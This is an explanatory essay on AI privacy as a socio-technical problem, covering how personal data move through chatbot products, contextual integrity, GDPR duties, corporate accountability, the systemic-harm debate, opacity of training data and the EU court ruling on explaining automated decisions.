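# AI privacy as a socio-technical problem: how ethical design, algorithmic opacity and corporate accountability interact

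## What does a socio-technical view of AI privacy look at?

AI privacy is the branch of data protection concerned with how AI systems, and the organisations that build and run them, obtain and use information about people. Lawyers call this information personal data when it concerns an identified or identifiable living person. Examples include a medical record and a series of chat messages that someone could trace to their writer. Much of the recent debate is about large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text, and the chatbots and assistants that companies build on them. Researchers who take a socio-technical view study the model together with its surroundings, including the design of the chat window, the company's business and the law that applies to it.

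### The route personal data take

The route data takes differs between products. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data in house, while one that rents access sends every query to a supplier. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, ties privacy risk to the phase of operation and the type of service. Data in a consumer chatbot passes through most of the usual stages.

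The developer of a large language model first needs text to train it. Much of this text comes from scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University, points out that scraping also collects personal details that were once hard to find, or that reached the web through a data breach. Users supply more text through their chats. The researchers read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six appear to train on these chats by default.

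In training, the developer adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts the collected text well. Models retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation, although the finished model does not store the text as a file. Deleting the original record afterwards does not remove it from the model.

Once people start using the product, many tell it private things. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 47% had discussed their health with the chatbot and 35% their finances. The system can also infer things that users never typed and reveal them in its replies. In *InferPriv* (2026), three current assistants almost never stated a user's sensitive attribute outright, but a second model that read only the assistant's reply could name it within three guesses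 in 16% to 25% of cases.

The company stores the conversation, often for longer than the user would guess. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) examines the rules for storing chats and training on them at several providers. Under the terms Anthropic introduced in September 2025, it keeps consumer chats for five years, or for 30 days if the user opts out of training. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down let OpenAI use the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. Stored chats can thus become training text for the next model.

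Agents add a further stage. An agent is a model that acts for its user over many steps, such as searching files or sending email. It chooses its own queries, so nobody knows in advance which documents it will open (*Privacy Conductor*, 2026). Data can leak at any of those steps, so a check on the final answer comes too late. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) surveys the ways these leaks can happen.

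Researchers have studied some stages of this route much more than others. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks of chats. Less than 8% dealt with inference, leaks through agents, or the piecing together of scattered public facts. These figures measure how much attention each problem has received, not how much harm it causes.

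### Faulty parts and faulty arrangements

A socio-technical system is technology together with the people, organisations, incentives and rules that determine what it does. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026) traces the idea to a 1951 study of British coal mines by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth. Managers had brought in new "longwall" methods of cutting coal, which upset the miners' established social order. Neither an engineer's efficiency model nor a purely social analysis could have predicted the results.

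In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI. Their chief example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman traced the explosion to a component, showing at televised hearings that a rubber seal failed in the cold. But some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the seal, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan later showed how the organisation had come to treat the danger as normal. On this account, if NASA replaces the seal but doesn't change the organisation, it will come to accept some other known danger. Kroll and colleagues go further, agreeing with engineers who study accidents that a system can fail even when every component works to specification.

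A privacy case from 2025 fits that stronger claim fairly well. ChatGPT users could share a conversation by link, and OpenAI made some of those shared chats available to search engines. Researchers then found passport numbers and medical records through Google. The model, the sharing link and Google's indexing had all worked normally. The exposure came from connecting a service in which people confide to a web that search engines index, though one could also blame careless users or an unclear button label. OpenAI fixed the arrangement with a single product decision, withdrawing the feature after a public outcry.

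Kroll and colleagues say they mean their definition of an AI system to be broad, and they include procurement, workplace culture and "political-economic forces" in it. The risk is that if everything belongs to the system, every failure counts as a system failure, and the claim that failures are systemic can never turn out false. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) conclude that technical fixes alone cannot cure such harms. But they draw on a review of 172 papers and frameworks about harm, which shows how researchers describe the problem and doesn't test any fix. A fairer test would be to take one failure at a time and check whether repairing the faulty part would have prevented it and would keep it from coming back.

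### Control, or appropriate flow

Whether something counts as a privacy failure depends on how privacy is defined. The most familiar definition is based on control. The legal scholar Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves", and in 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis spoke of a right to decide how far one's thoughts and feelings reach others. Shmatikov's lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* present both definitions. Companies apply the idea through notice and consent. They publish a policy, and the customer agrees or goes elsewhere. An advantage is that the decision stays with the person concerned. But few people read the policies, which would take hundreds of hours. Also, a user who describes her sister's illness to a chatbot consents only for herself.

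Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a different account, which she restated in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). Privacy, for her, is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it comes from, such as medicine, school or friendship. Five parameters describe any flow:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
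- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes.

Consent is one of many transmission principles, which are the conditions under which information flows. Others include confidentiality, purchase and a judge's warrant. Judging a flow requires specifying its transmission principle as well as the sender, the recipient, the subject and the type of information.

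Suppose a patient uses her clinic's messaging service to write to her doctor about the side effects of an antidepressant. An AI tool in the service drafts the doctor's replies, and the company behind the tool keeps the messages to train its next model.

| Parameter | The message reaches the doctor | The message reaches the model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The clinic, through its software |
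| Recipient | The treating doctor | The company that develops the model |
| Type of information | Symptoms and medication | Symptoms and medication |
| Transmission principle | Medical confidentiality | The supplier's contract and default settings |

The new recipient has no part in treating the patient, and on Nissenbaum's theory that alone is enough to raise a presumption against the flow, even though the message is unchanged and nobody has broken into anything. Here the sender and the transmission principle have changed too, as they often do when a new company enters. Researchers can separate these effects in written test cases. In those used by *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a colleague knows of someone's chronic illness, and only the person asking about it varies, from a consulting specialist to an employer to a journalist.

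The presumption against a new flow of information can be overturned. Nissenbaum would next weigh the interests of everyone affected, then wider moral and political values, and then the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear that what they say will be passed on may lie to their doctors or stay away, which undermines medical care. The same reasoning can favour a new flow, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials against a patient's wishes. A developer could try to argue that better medical software also justifies a new flow, but the burden of proof would be on the developer.

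The scheme also has a gap that matters for AI. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". For example, the clinic might let the developer have the message solely to draft a reply, and the developer might later train on it. Both uses involve the same sender, recipient and information, so the existing parameters distinguish them only if the transmission principle specifies the permitted use.

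Nissenbaum cites two large surveys in which respondents attended to all five parameters when judging information flows. Tran and colleagues got a different result. They showed each of their 300 respondents 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations, and varied seven factors at random. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details affected what respondents found appropriate, but whether the data went to a hospital or a big technology company had no detectable effect. This gives some support to the control theory and is a difficulty for the table above, which relies heavily on changes of recipient. However, the scenarios all began with chats that a technology company already held, and Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may have objected to any onward sharing. The result may therefore not extend to a message sent to a doctor, which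 is subject to much older norms.

### The legal vocabulary

European privacy law draws on both ideas. Its main statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. The clinic is the controller when it uses the patient's message to treat her. A supplier that decides to train its own model on the message would be the controller for that training.

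A controller needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Legal bases include consent, the performance of a contract, and legitimate interests, which permit use without consent if the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh it. Health data need a further justification. The controller must also keep to the purpose for which it collected the data (purpose limitation) and collect no more than that purpose requires (data minimisation). Before it starts anything likely to put people at high risk, it must analyse the dangers and the measures against them in writing (an impact assessment). It must build protection into the system from the start (privacy by design). The supervisory authority, an independent public regulator in each country, investigates complaints and can order changes or impose fines.

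These rules also apply to software that acts on its own. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, says that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal information. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) describe a persistent problem in identifying the accountable controllers when several companies build a product in layers. The United States had no general federal counterpart to the GDPR when King and colleagues wrote in 2025. California's privacy act, which they call the broadest state law, gives residents rights such as having their data deleted but does not forbid its collection.

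### Who answers to whom

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or even a journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to check than the common use of the word, which often means little more than good behaviour. Bad publicity can count as a consequence, as can a fine. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

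By Bovens's definition, a privacy policy on a website is not accountability, however candid it is, because it addresses the general public and gives no particular body the power to question the company. A supervisory authority that demands the developer's training records, and can penalise the company for what they show, meets every part of the definition. Bovens wrote about public bodies in the EU, so applying his definition to companies extends it, but its parts still fit fairly well.

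Design, opacity and accountability may depend on one another. Design means the choices that determine what data a product collects, keeps and shares, including where the opt-out switch goes. A system is opaque when the people it affects, or those who oversee it, cannot find out what it does with data, whether because of secrecy or because of how the model works. A body that holds companies to account cannot question conduct it cannot see, and Müller (2020) observes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that people cannot enforce their rights when they cannot identify whom to hold responsible. What a regulator can see depends partly on design, such as whether the developer kept a record of its sources. A company may have little reason to pay for such records if companies without them face no consequences.

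This circle is plausible but so far only a hypothesis. A chatbot that runs entirely on the user's phone can keep conversations private with no regulator involved, and an authority may be able to penalise a company for lacking a legal basis without looking inside its model. Each element can improve without the others if such cases are common, but if they are rare, a reform that addresses only one of the three will tend to be held up by the other two.

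## Are AI privacy failures systemic or isolated?

Unlike isolated privacy failures, systemic ones come back after a company repairs the faulty part. Regulators can handle isolated failures case by case, but they would have to change rules or incentives to stop systemic ones.

Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law and AI regulation at Oxford, argued in his book *The Privacy Fallacy* (2023) that privacy failures are systemic. He defended the argument against his critics in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1* (2025) and a sequel. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

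1. Data about one person also reveal something about other people.
2. By combining data, companies can infer facts that nobody disclosed to them.
3. One person's consent cannot cover effects on others, or inferences that she could not foresee.
4. Companies profit from collecting data and do not bear most of the costs.
5. Privacy failures will therefore recur even if no company or employee goes rogue.

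### Data about one person reveal others

Cofone calls personal data relational, meaning that data about one person also reveal something about others. A genetic test, for example, also reveals information about the customer's relatives. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, gives a less obvious example based on a real programme in which the FBI gave 19 companies and research groups access to photographs of prisoners' tattoos. She imagines a company that uses such photographs to build software for identifying gang members. Adam's tattoo enters the database while he is in prison, and the software later leads the police to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

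Giving Adam a right to refuse would protect Ben here, because Adam would probably use it. Viljoen then changes the story so that Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He uploads the photographs himself to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website. Nobody has coerced Adam, and the data are used for the purpose he had in mind, but Ben still ends up in detention. Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. In her view, the law deals almost entirely with vertical relations.

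The number of people affected can be very large. Viljoen cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected data through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed the app. The firm used their networks of friends to obtain the profiles of some 87 million users, more than 300 for each person who installed it.

The effects of relational data on third parties are clearly common, but they can be good or bad. The genetic test may warn a cousin of a disease early enough to treat it, and Viljoen stresses that links between people account for much of the social value of data.

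### Facts that nobody disclosed

An inference is a conclusion that someone draws about a person from other data, without the person disclosing it. In *The Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff imagines a psychiatry research group that trains a model to detect depression from speech recordings. Patients volunteer their voices and medical records, hoping to improve diagnosis. The group later passes the model to a company that makes software for screening job applicants, and the software estimates from a video interview whether an applicant is depressed. The applicant gave the researchers no data, and the patients never agreed to help employers turn away people who share their illness.

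The applicant loses what Mühlhoff calls predictive privacy. He defines a violation as predicting personal information about someone without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The applicant could lose the job even if the prediction is wrong.

Older kinds of privacy violation need the victim's own records. A hacker breaks into those records, and someone who re-identifies data puts names back on records that were published without them. In the 1990s, for example, Latanya Sweeney used the voter register to identify the governor of Massachusetts in a set of supposedly anonymous medical records. But a model can predict private facts about someone who isn't in its data, because it has learned patterns from other people.

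This also limits what one person can achieve by withholding her data. Mühlhoff compares data sharing to car exhaust, because each driver causes little harm and most of it falls on others, but he notes two differences. Halving the number of cars would make the air roughly twice as clean, but half of a platform's users will often supply enough data to train a model that the platform can apply to everyone. He concedes that this model would probably be less accurate. Exhaust is also always harmful, whereas a prediction can help, as when a patient chooses an AI diagnosis because it promises better treatment.

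Cofone (2026), in *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, applies the point to data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of people. A woman hiding from an abusive former partner can ask each broker to delete her record, but a broker that complies may still be able to work out where she lives from her relatives' records, her past jobs and location signals from devices. Even an imprecise inference can endanger her, because a list of five possible addresses that includes hers would make her much easier to find.

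Cofone concludes that existing privacy regimes suffer from "a category error, not an enforcement failure". Stricter enforcement would get more records deleted but leave brokers just as able to make inferences. The argument is persuasive for inferred data, but giving up on deletion would be a mistake. Cofone accepts that an abuser may find a victim's current address on a broker's website, and deleting the record prevents that.

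Consent has a similar problem. Cofone thinks that clicking "agree" on terms offered to millions of people does not amount to consent, though he does not dismiss consent as such. Even a user who read every policy could not see how a company would combine her data with other people's, and her consent, however well informed, would not cover those other people.

### Why people sell their data too cheaply

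A company that buys Adam's data pays nothing to Ben, who is outside the deal, so the price leaves out the effect on him. Economists call such an effect an externality, or spillover. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a data market with these spillovers. A simplified example with two people illustrates the main idea.

Anna and Bea each have a trait that a platform would like to know, such as how much they would pay for a flight. The platform's uncertainty about each trait, measured as variance, is 1. The two traits have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the women are sisters. If Anna sells her data, the platform learns her trait exactly and also removes 0.8² = 64% of its uncertainty about Bea's. Each woman would need €100 to make up for full exposure, but full knowledge is worth only €50 per person to the platform. Because the information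 is worth less to the buyer than to the sellers, one would expect no sale.

But suppose Bea expects Anna to sell. Then 64% of Bea's trait will leak anyway, and selling her own data exposes only the other 36%, so she will accept €36. Anna reasons the same way about Bea. The platform pays €72 in total for information worth €100 to it, and makes €28. The two women lose privacy worth €200, which leaves them €128 worse off between them after the payment.

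It is also an equilibrium at that price for neither woman to sell, because neither would gain by changing her mind alone. If Bea refuses to sell, Anna would give up €100 of privacy for €36 by selling, so she refuses too. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer its users towards the outcome it prefers.

Two sisters could stop the platform from getting their data by agreeing to withhold it. To guarantee that both shared, whatever each expected the other to do, the platform would have to offer one the full €100 and the other €36, which together is more than the data are worth to it. Millions of strangers would have much more trouble reaching such an agreement, and most of them assume, usually correctly, that other people are already sharing.

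The platform doesn't need those expectations if some people care less about privacy than others. If Anna would accept €30 for full exposure, she sells at that price whatever Bea does. The platform gets information worth €50 about Anna and €32 about Bea. Bea loses €64 of privacy without selling anything or being paid. Acemoglu and colleagues emphasise this mixture, in which people who care little about privacy reveal information about people who care a lot. One of their examples has two groups of ten people, and even fairly weak correlations between the groups can make the whole market do more harm than good. In their model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

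The market can also work well under some conditions. If people value their privacy at less than the platform values the information, a sale makes sense for everyone. If the people who care most about privacy have traits unrelated to anyone else's, other people's sales do not expose them. And if Anna and Bea each put the cost of exposure above about €139, even the discounted price would exceed €50 and the platform would not buy their data.

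These results are about a model, and the sums depend on how much real people would pay to keep a trait private. The published version also adds random noise to each person's data, so its figures differ. In the model, Bea asks for only €36 even though she values her privacy at €100. That is a good reason to distrust some economists' inference that people would pay little for privacy because most of them hand over data for small benefits.

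### When a loss is a harm

So far the argument has concerned privacy loss, which occurs whenever others learn more about someone. Privacy harm is the wrongful exploitation of that knowledge. In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2* (2025), Cofone distinguishes both from consequential harms, such as identity theft or a higher insurance premium. *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference* (Zeide, 2024), a review of Cofone's book, explains the distinction with the example of Google getting better at estimating what a traveller would pay for a flight. The traveller loses some privacy even if she never finds out and nothing else happens to her.

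Courts often look only for consequences. Zeide describes a case in which the credit agency TransUnion wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists. The US Supreme Court dismissed most of their claims because they could not prove that anyone outside the company had seen the reports. Under Cofone's account, a court could recognise a wrong without such proof.

Separating loss from harm also exposes a gap in the systemic argument. Nikita Aggarwal, another law professor who commented on the book, objected that much data processing is useful. She argued that in consumer finance it can increase people's autonomy as well as undermine it. A lender that knows more about an applicant may approve a loan it would otherwise have refused. In his reply, Cofone agreed that it would be "bad law and bad policy" to call all data collection harmful. But he argued that asking whether the person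 agreed, the usual way of telling good uses from bad ones, no longer works very well.

He proposes asking instead whether a company has exploited people by causing them unjustified privacy losses for private gain. Zeide finds this straightforward in cases like Grindr, a dating app that shared its users' sexual orientation and HIV status with third parties, but she asks about harder ones. Schools monitor pupils' messages and reading to prevent self-harm and violence, which may save some pupils and discourage others from exploring ideas. Schools don't profit from this, so a definition based on private gain gives little guidance. Ben's case is difficult for the same reason, because the police who detain him are not trying to make money, even if the software company is.

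Relational data and inference make privacy losses systemic almost by definition, since nearly any large collection of data will reveal something about people outside it. For Cofone, privacy harms are systemic only if companies also have a steady incentive to exploit what they learn. The spillover model explains only part of that incentive. It explains why a platform can buy data cheaply, but whether the platform then uses the data against people depends on its business.

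### Repeated failures and systemic ones

A failure can happen many times without being systemic. Intel once sold processors that made errors in division. Every affected chip had the same fault, and replacing the chip stopped the errors. Kroll and colleagues count the fault among the failures that complete testing would have revealed.

Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its risk department ran a stress test that found the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. Rates rose, and about two and a half years after the test, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. Because the test had correctly identified the risk, a better one would not have helped.

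Kroll and colleagues find this pattern in many disasters, where somebody usually knows about the danger but pressure to grow, keep to a schedule or avoid bringing bad news stops the organisation from acting on it. Before the Chernobyl explosion, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep powering factories that had quotas to meet. The operators on the late shift then failed to recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state. Boeing, under commercial pressure, told regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence to justify using it on the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently on the new aircraft, and fatal crashes followed.

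The depression model in Mühlhoff's example is a fairly close privacy parallel to the Boeing case. It also moves to a new setting, from a clinic where it may work well to a hiring process nobody designed it for. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal the problem in either setting.

The comparison with disasters has limits, however, because nobody at an airline wants a crash, whereas a company may want to make the inferences its users would object to. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which adapts safety engineering to AI, makes the related point that engineers agree a plane which could crash is unsafe, but people disagree about what counts as an acceptable outcome from an AI system. An organisation could apply all the lessons of Chernobyl and still decide to sell the depression model to employers.

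Cofone also uses the word "systemic" differently from Kroll and colleagues. For Cofone, systemic harms come from unequal power, and he writes that injuries from defective products may be systematic without being systemic. Kroll and colleagues take cars as a model case of a systemic problem. They follow the campaigner Ralph Nader, who in 1965 attacked the car industry for blaming each crash on a reckless driver. Their definition is more useful for testing whether AI privacy failures are systemic, because it is easier to check whether a failure continued after a repair than whether unequal power caused it.

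By that test, some privacy failures are plain negligence. If an engineer leaves a database of patients' genetic data open to the internet, closing it ends the exposure. The failure may still be systemic if managers had cut the time for checking, but that explanation needs evidence from the case itself, such as a skipped review or an ignored warning.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a mixed case. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, observe that it centred on the illegal sharing and use of data. The public and regulators focused on that offence, for which they could hold particular people and companies responsible. Their response did not stop other campaigns from using AI to target small groups of voters with political messages. The case may therefore seem closed to someone who objects mainly to the sharing, but not to someone who objects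 to the targeting.

### Who answers for a systemic failure

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues add that no individual could be held accountable for those broader effects. This is troubling because, if the system is at fault, the executive who approved a product and the engineer who ignored a warning may both claim that they were only parts of it.

Blaming an individual can also be a mistake. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. The automated driving system had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that did nearly all the driving. Kroll and colleagues call such a person a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Blaming careless users for the ChatGPT conversations that turned up on Google risks a similar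 mistake, since OpenAI had decided what the sharing button did.

Organisations that run dangerous technology safely seem to avoid both mistakes. According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations investigate accidents to improve the system and do not treat punishment as the main remedy. They also make clear in advance who is accountable for each decision.

Rismani and colleagues assign that responsibility by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers developed for complex technology. Analysts first list the losses that matter to the people affected and the conditions that could lead to those losses. Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for control actions that would be dangerous to take, omit or mistime, and work out how each could happen.

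In the earlier example of the clinic whose AI supplier trains on patients' messages, the patients lose their confidentiality. A clinic manager controls the supplier through a contract, and the supplier's product team controls what the software stores. The manager might sign a contract that doesn't exclude training, and the product team might turn training on by default. The failure still comes from how the clinic and supplier interact, but a particular person or team is responsible for each dangerous decision.

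Rismani and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators for artists. They examined how well it fits AI and what it lets analysts see, but not whether it prevents harm, particularly privacy harm. The method at least shows that one can call a failure systemic and still name the people who should have acted. Cofone's own proposal would also hold companies responsible, by making them liable for exploiting personal data.

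### What incident records can show

Researchers could test whether AI privacy failures are systemic by collecting many cases and checking what caused each failure and whether it recurred. Records of these failures come mainly from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) traces the AI Incident Database to the example of aviation, where accident reporting helped make flying much safer.

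The three collections are now fairly large. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 news articles from them to classify how people and organisations respond to incidents. An earlier team reviewed 321 incidents to build a taxonomy of AI privacy risks, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). Such a taxonomy sorts failures by what went wrong for the people affected, so it cannot settle whether a single faulty part or the way the whole system was set up caused them.

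*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closer to what a test would need. It merged duplicate reports into 1,901 incidents and used two language models to code each one by type of risk and by the organisation that provided or deployed the system. It also recorded when the harm began, where the sources gave a date. With data like these, one could follow a single company and check whether the same type of privacy failure returned after a repair.

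Even then, repeated failures would not reveal their cause, as with Intel's chips. A rising count of incidents would not show much by itself either, because more people use AI each year and journalists pay it more attention. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor rely on news articles, while the detailed records that could identify causes usually stay inside the companies. Investigators can recover an aircraft's flight recorder, but Kroll and colleagues write that software teams record changes to their goals in improvised documents, if at all.

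News reports are also a poor guide to harms from inference. A journalist can report a leaked database, but an applicant whom a model has marked as depressed will probably never learn why she was turned down. The harms that Cofone's argument predicts are therefore among the least likely to appear in the collections, so the thesis is hard to confirm or refute by counting incidents.

Some findings would still count against the view that AI privacy failures are systemic. If failures clustered in a few careless companies while competitors with the same business model and similar data avoided them, that would suggest bad management rather than a systemic fault. Evidence that simple fixes last would also weaken the view. For example, OpenAI withdrew its searchable shared chats in 2025, and if no company exposes private conversations in a similar way over the next several years, that failure will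 look isolated. The view would also be weaker if companies that had to pay for the harm they caused failed as often as those that did not, because it relies on companies escaping those costs.

Researchers could test the claim about inference more directly by training a model with and without the data of people who opt out, then comparing how well it predicts those people's traits. If opting out made the predictions much worse, individual control would protect people better than Cofone and Mühlhoff suppose. The result would depend largely on how closely people's traits are related. At a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.8, Anna's data would remove only 9% of the platform's uncertainty about Bea, although the data of many people like Anna could remove much more.

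## How does opacity hide what companies do with personal data?

For a commercial chatbot, only the developer could run that experiment, because nobody else has both the training data and the list of people who opted out. The remedy for opacity like this depends on its cause, since a court can order a company to hand over a secret document but not one that it never wrote.

### Why outsiders cannot see

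The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016): deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of models that learn their own rules. Two other kinds matter for AI privacy. They arise when interfaces make choices hard to find and when companies don't know where their own data came from.

Companies can deliberately keep the sources of their training data secret. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, argued in a lawsuit that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). If a data supplier sold someone's old forum posts to a developer, the person who wrote them would probably never find out.

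A company can also describe a practice openly but in terms that most readers lack the technical knowledge to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic state that they may "de-identify" personal data before using it. A user could easily take this to mean that nobody can trace her chats to her, but King and colleagues point out that a chat without names may still contain enough detail to identify its writer. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person.

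The complexity of machine-learning models hides the inferences they make about people. A lender's model might learn to treat certain purchases as a sign of illness, although nobody gave it health data. The lender's engineers could inspect every number in the model without finding a rule to show an applicant. Even if the lender disclosed the model, outsiders would have to test its behaviour to find out what it had learned.

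Interfaces can hide from users that they have a choice. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone" and turns it on by default. King and colleagues call this wording "guiltshaming", because a user who wants privacy has to refuse to help other people. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. The ruling concerned a clause about where users could sue, but the same screens introduce users to all the other terms.

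Finally, a company may not know whose data it has. California legislators have considered a bill, AB 412, that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. In Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), Joe Mullin objects that this information often does not exist. Personal data pose the same problem, since a developer that has copied billions of web pages may not know whose medical records are among them. But this is partly the developer's choice, because it could have logged which sites it copied and when.

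### What studies of disclosure found

King and colleagues studied the six developers' policies by hand. They started from each company's main privacy policy, mostly as it stood in May 2025, and followed links to sub-policies, help pages and notices in the chat window, which gave them 28 documents. Each researcher coded some of the documents for practices such as training and storage, and a colleague checked the coding.

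The researchers had trouble assembling the companies' documents. They needed six for OpenAI alone, and nearly every company described some practices only in a sub-policy. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training. The evidence that Amazon trains on chats is a notice in its chat window about using "interactions" to improve AI models, and the researchers' table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Their finding that all six companies train on chats by default is therefore less certain for Amazon than for the other five.

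Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, and Meta gave users no clear way to opt out of training. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. Companies typically left business customers' data out of training unless the customer opted in, so an employee's chats at work may be better protected than their chats at home.

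A study of policies can show only what companies disclose, and other developers may remove names without saying so. Events can also make a policy out of date. Mireshghallah and Li note that in May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats even if users had deleted them.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their main AI model. The indicators cover far more than privacy, ranging from the model's training data to its effects on society. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data and how people use the models were among the subjects companies revealed least about.

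The fall is partly due to changes the researchers made in 2025. They rewrote the indicators, made several stricter and added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, but the new indicators applied to them too. Better evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed.

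IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, so building such models does not require secrecy. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be able to insist on answers before they sign a contract, but someone opening a free chatbot account cannot. The scores also depend on effort, because companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers did considerably better. A high score does not prove good conduct, since a company could earn points by accurately describing practices its users would hate.

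### When an explanation conflicts with a trade secret

The GDPR requires a controller to tell people what it does with their data and why. People also have a right of access, so they can ask a controller what data it holds about them, where it got the data and who has received them. If a controller makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

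The EU Court of Justice considered what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain it. A court later found that the company had not explained enough, but the officials responsible for enforcing that decision thought it had already complied. The customer went to court again, and the court in Vienna referred the question to the Court of Justice.

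The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data, in a form an ordinary person could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not use it to check or contest the result. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might explain that the customer would have passed after three years at the same address instead of one.

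A company can give that answer without publishing its formula, which removes much of the conflict with trade secrets. A single answer reveals fairly little, although a rival who collected thousands of them might be able to reconstruct the model, and some kinds of explanation can leak other people's data.

The Court also decided that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court did not accept Austria's general rule against access where it would endanger a business secret, because national law cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance.

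After the ruling, a company can still claim secrecy, but it can no longer decide for itself whether the claim is valid. The customer still depends on an authority having the time and skill to examine a scoring model. The ruling also covers only automated decisions about a person. If a clinic's AI supplier trains a model on a patient's messages, she can ask what data the supplier holds and why. But this part of the right of access would not help her, because training a model is not in itself a decision about her.

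### Laws on training data

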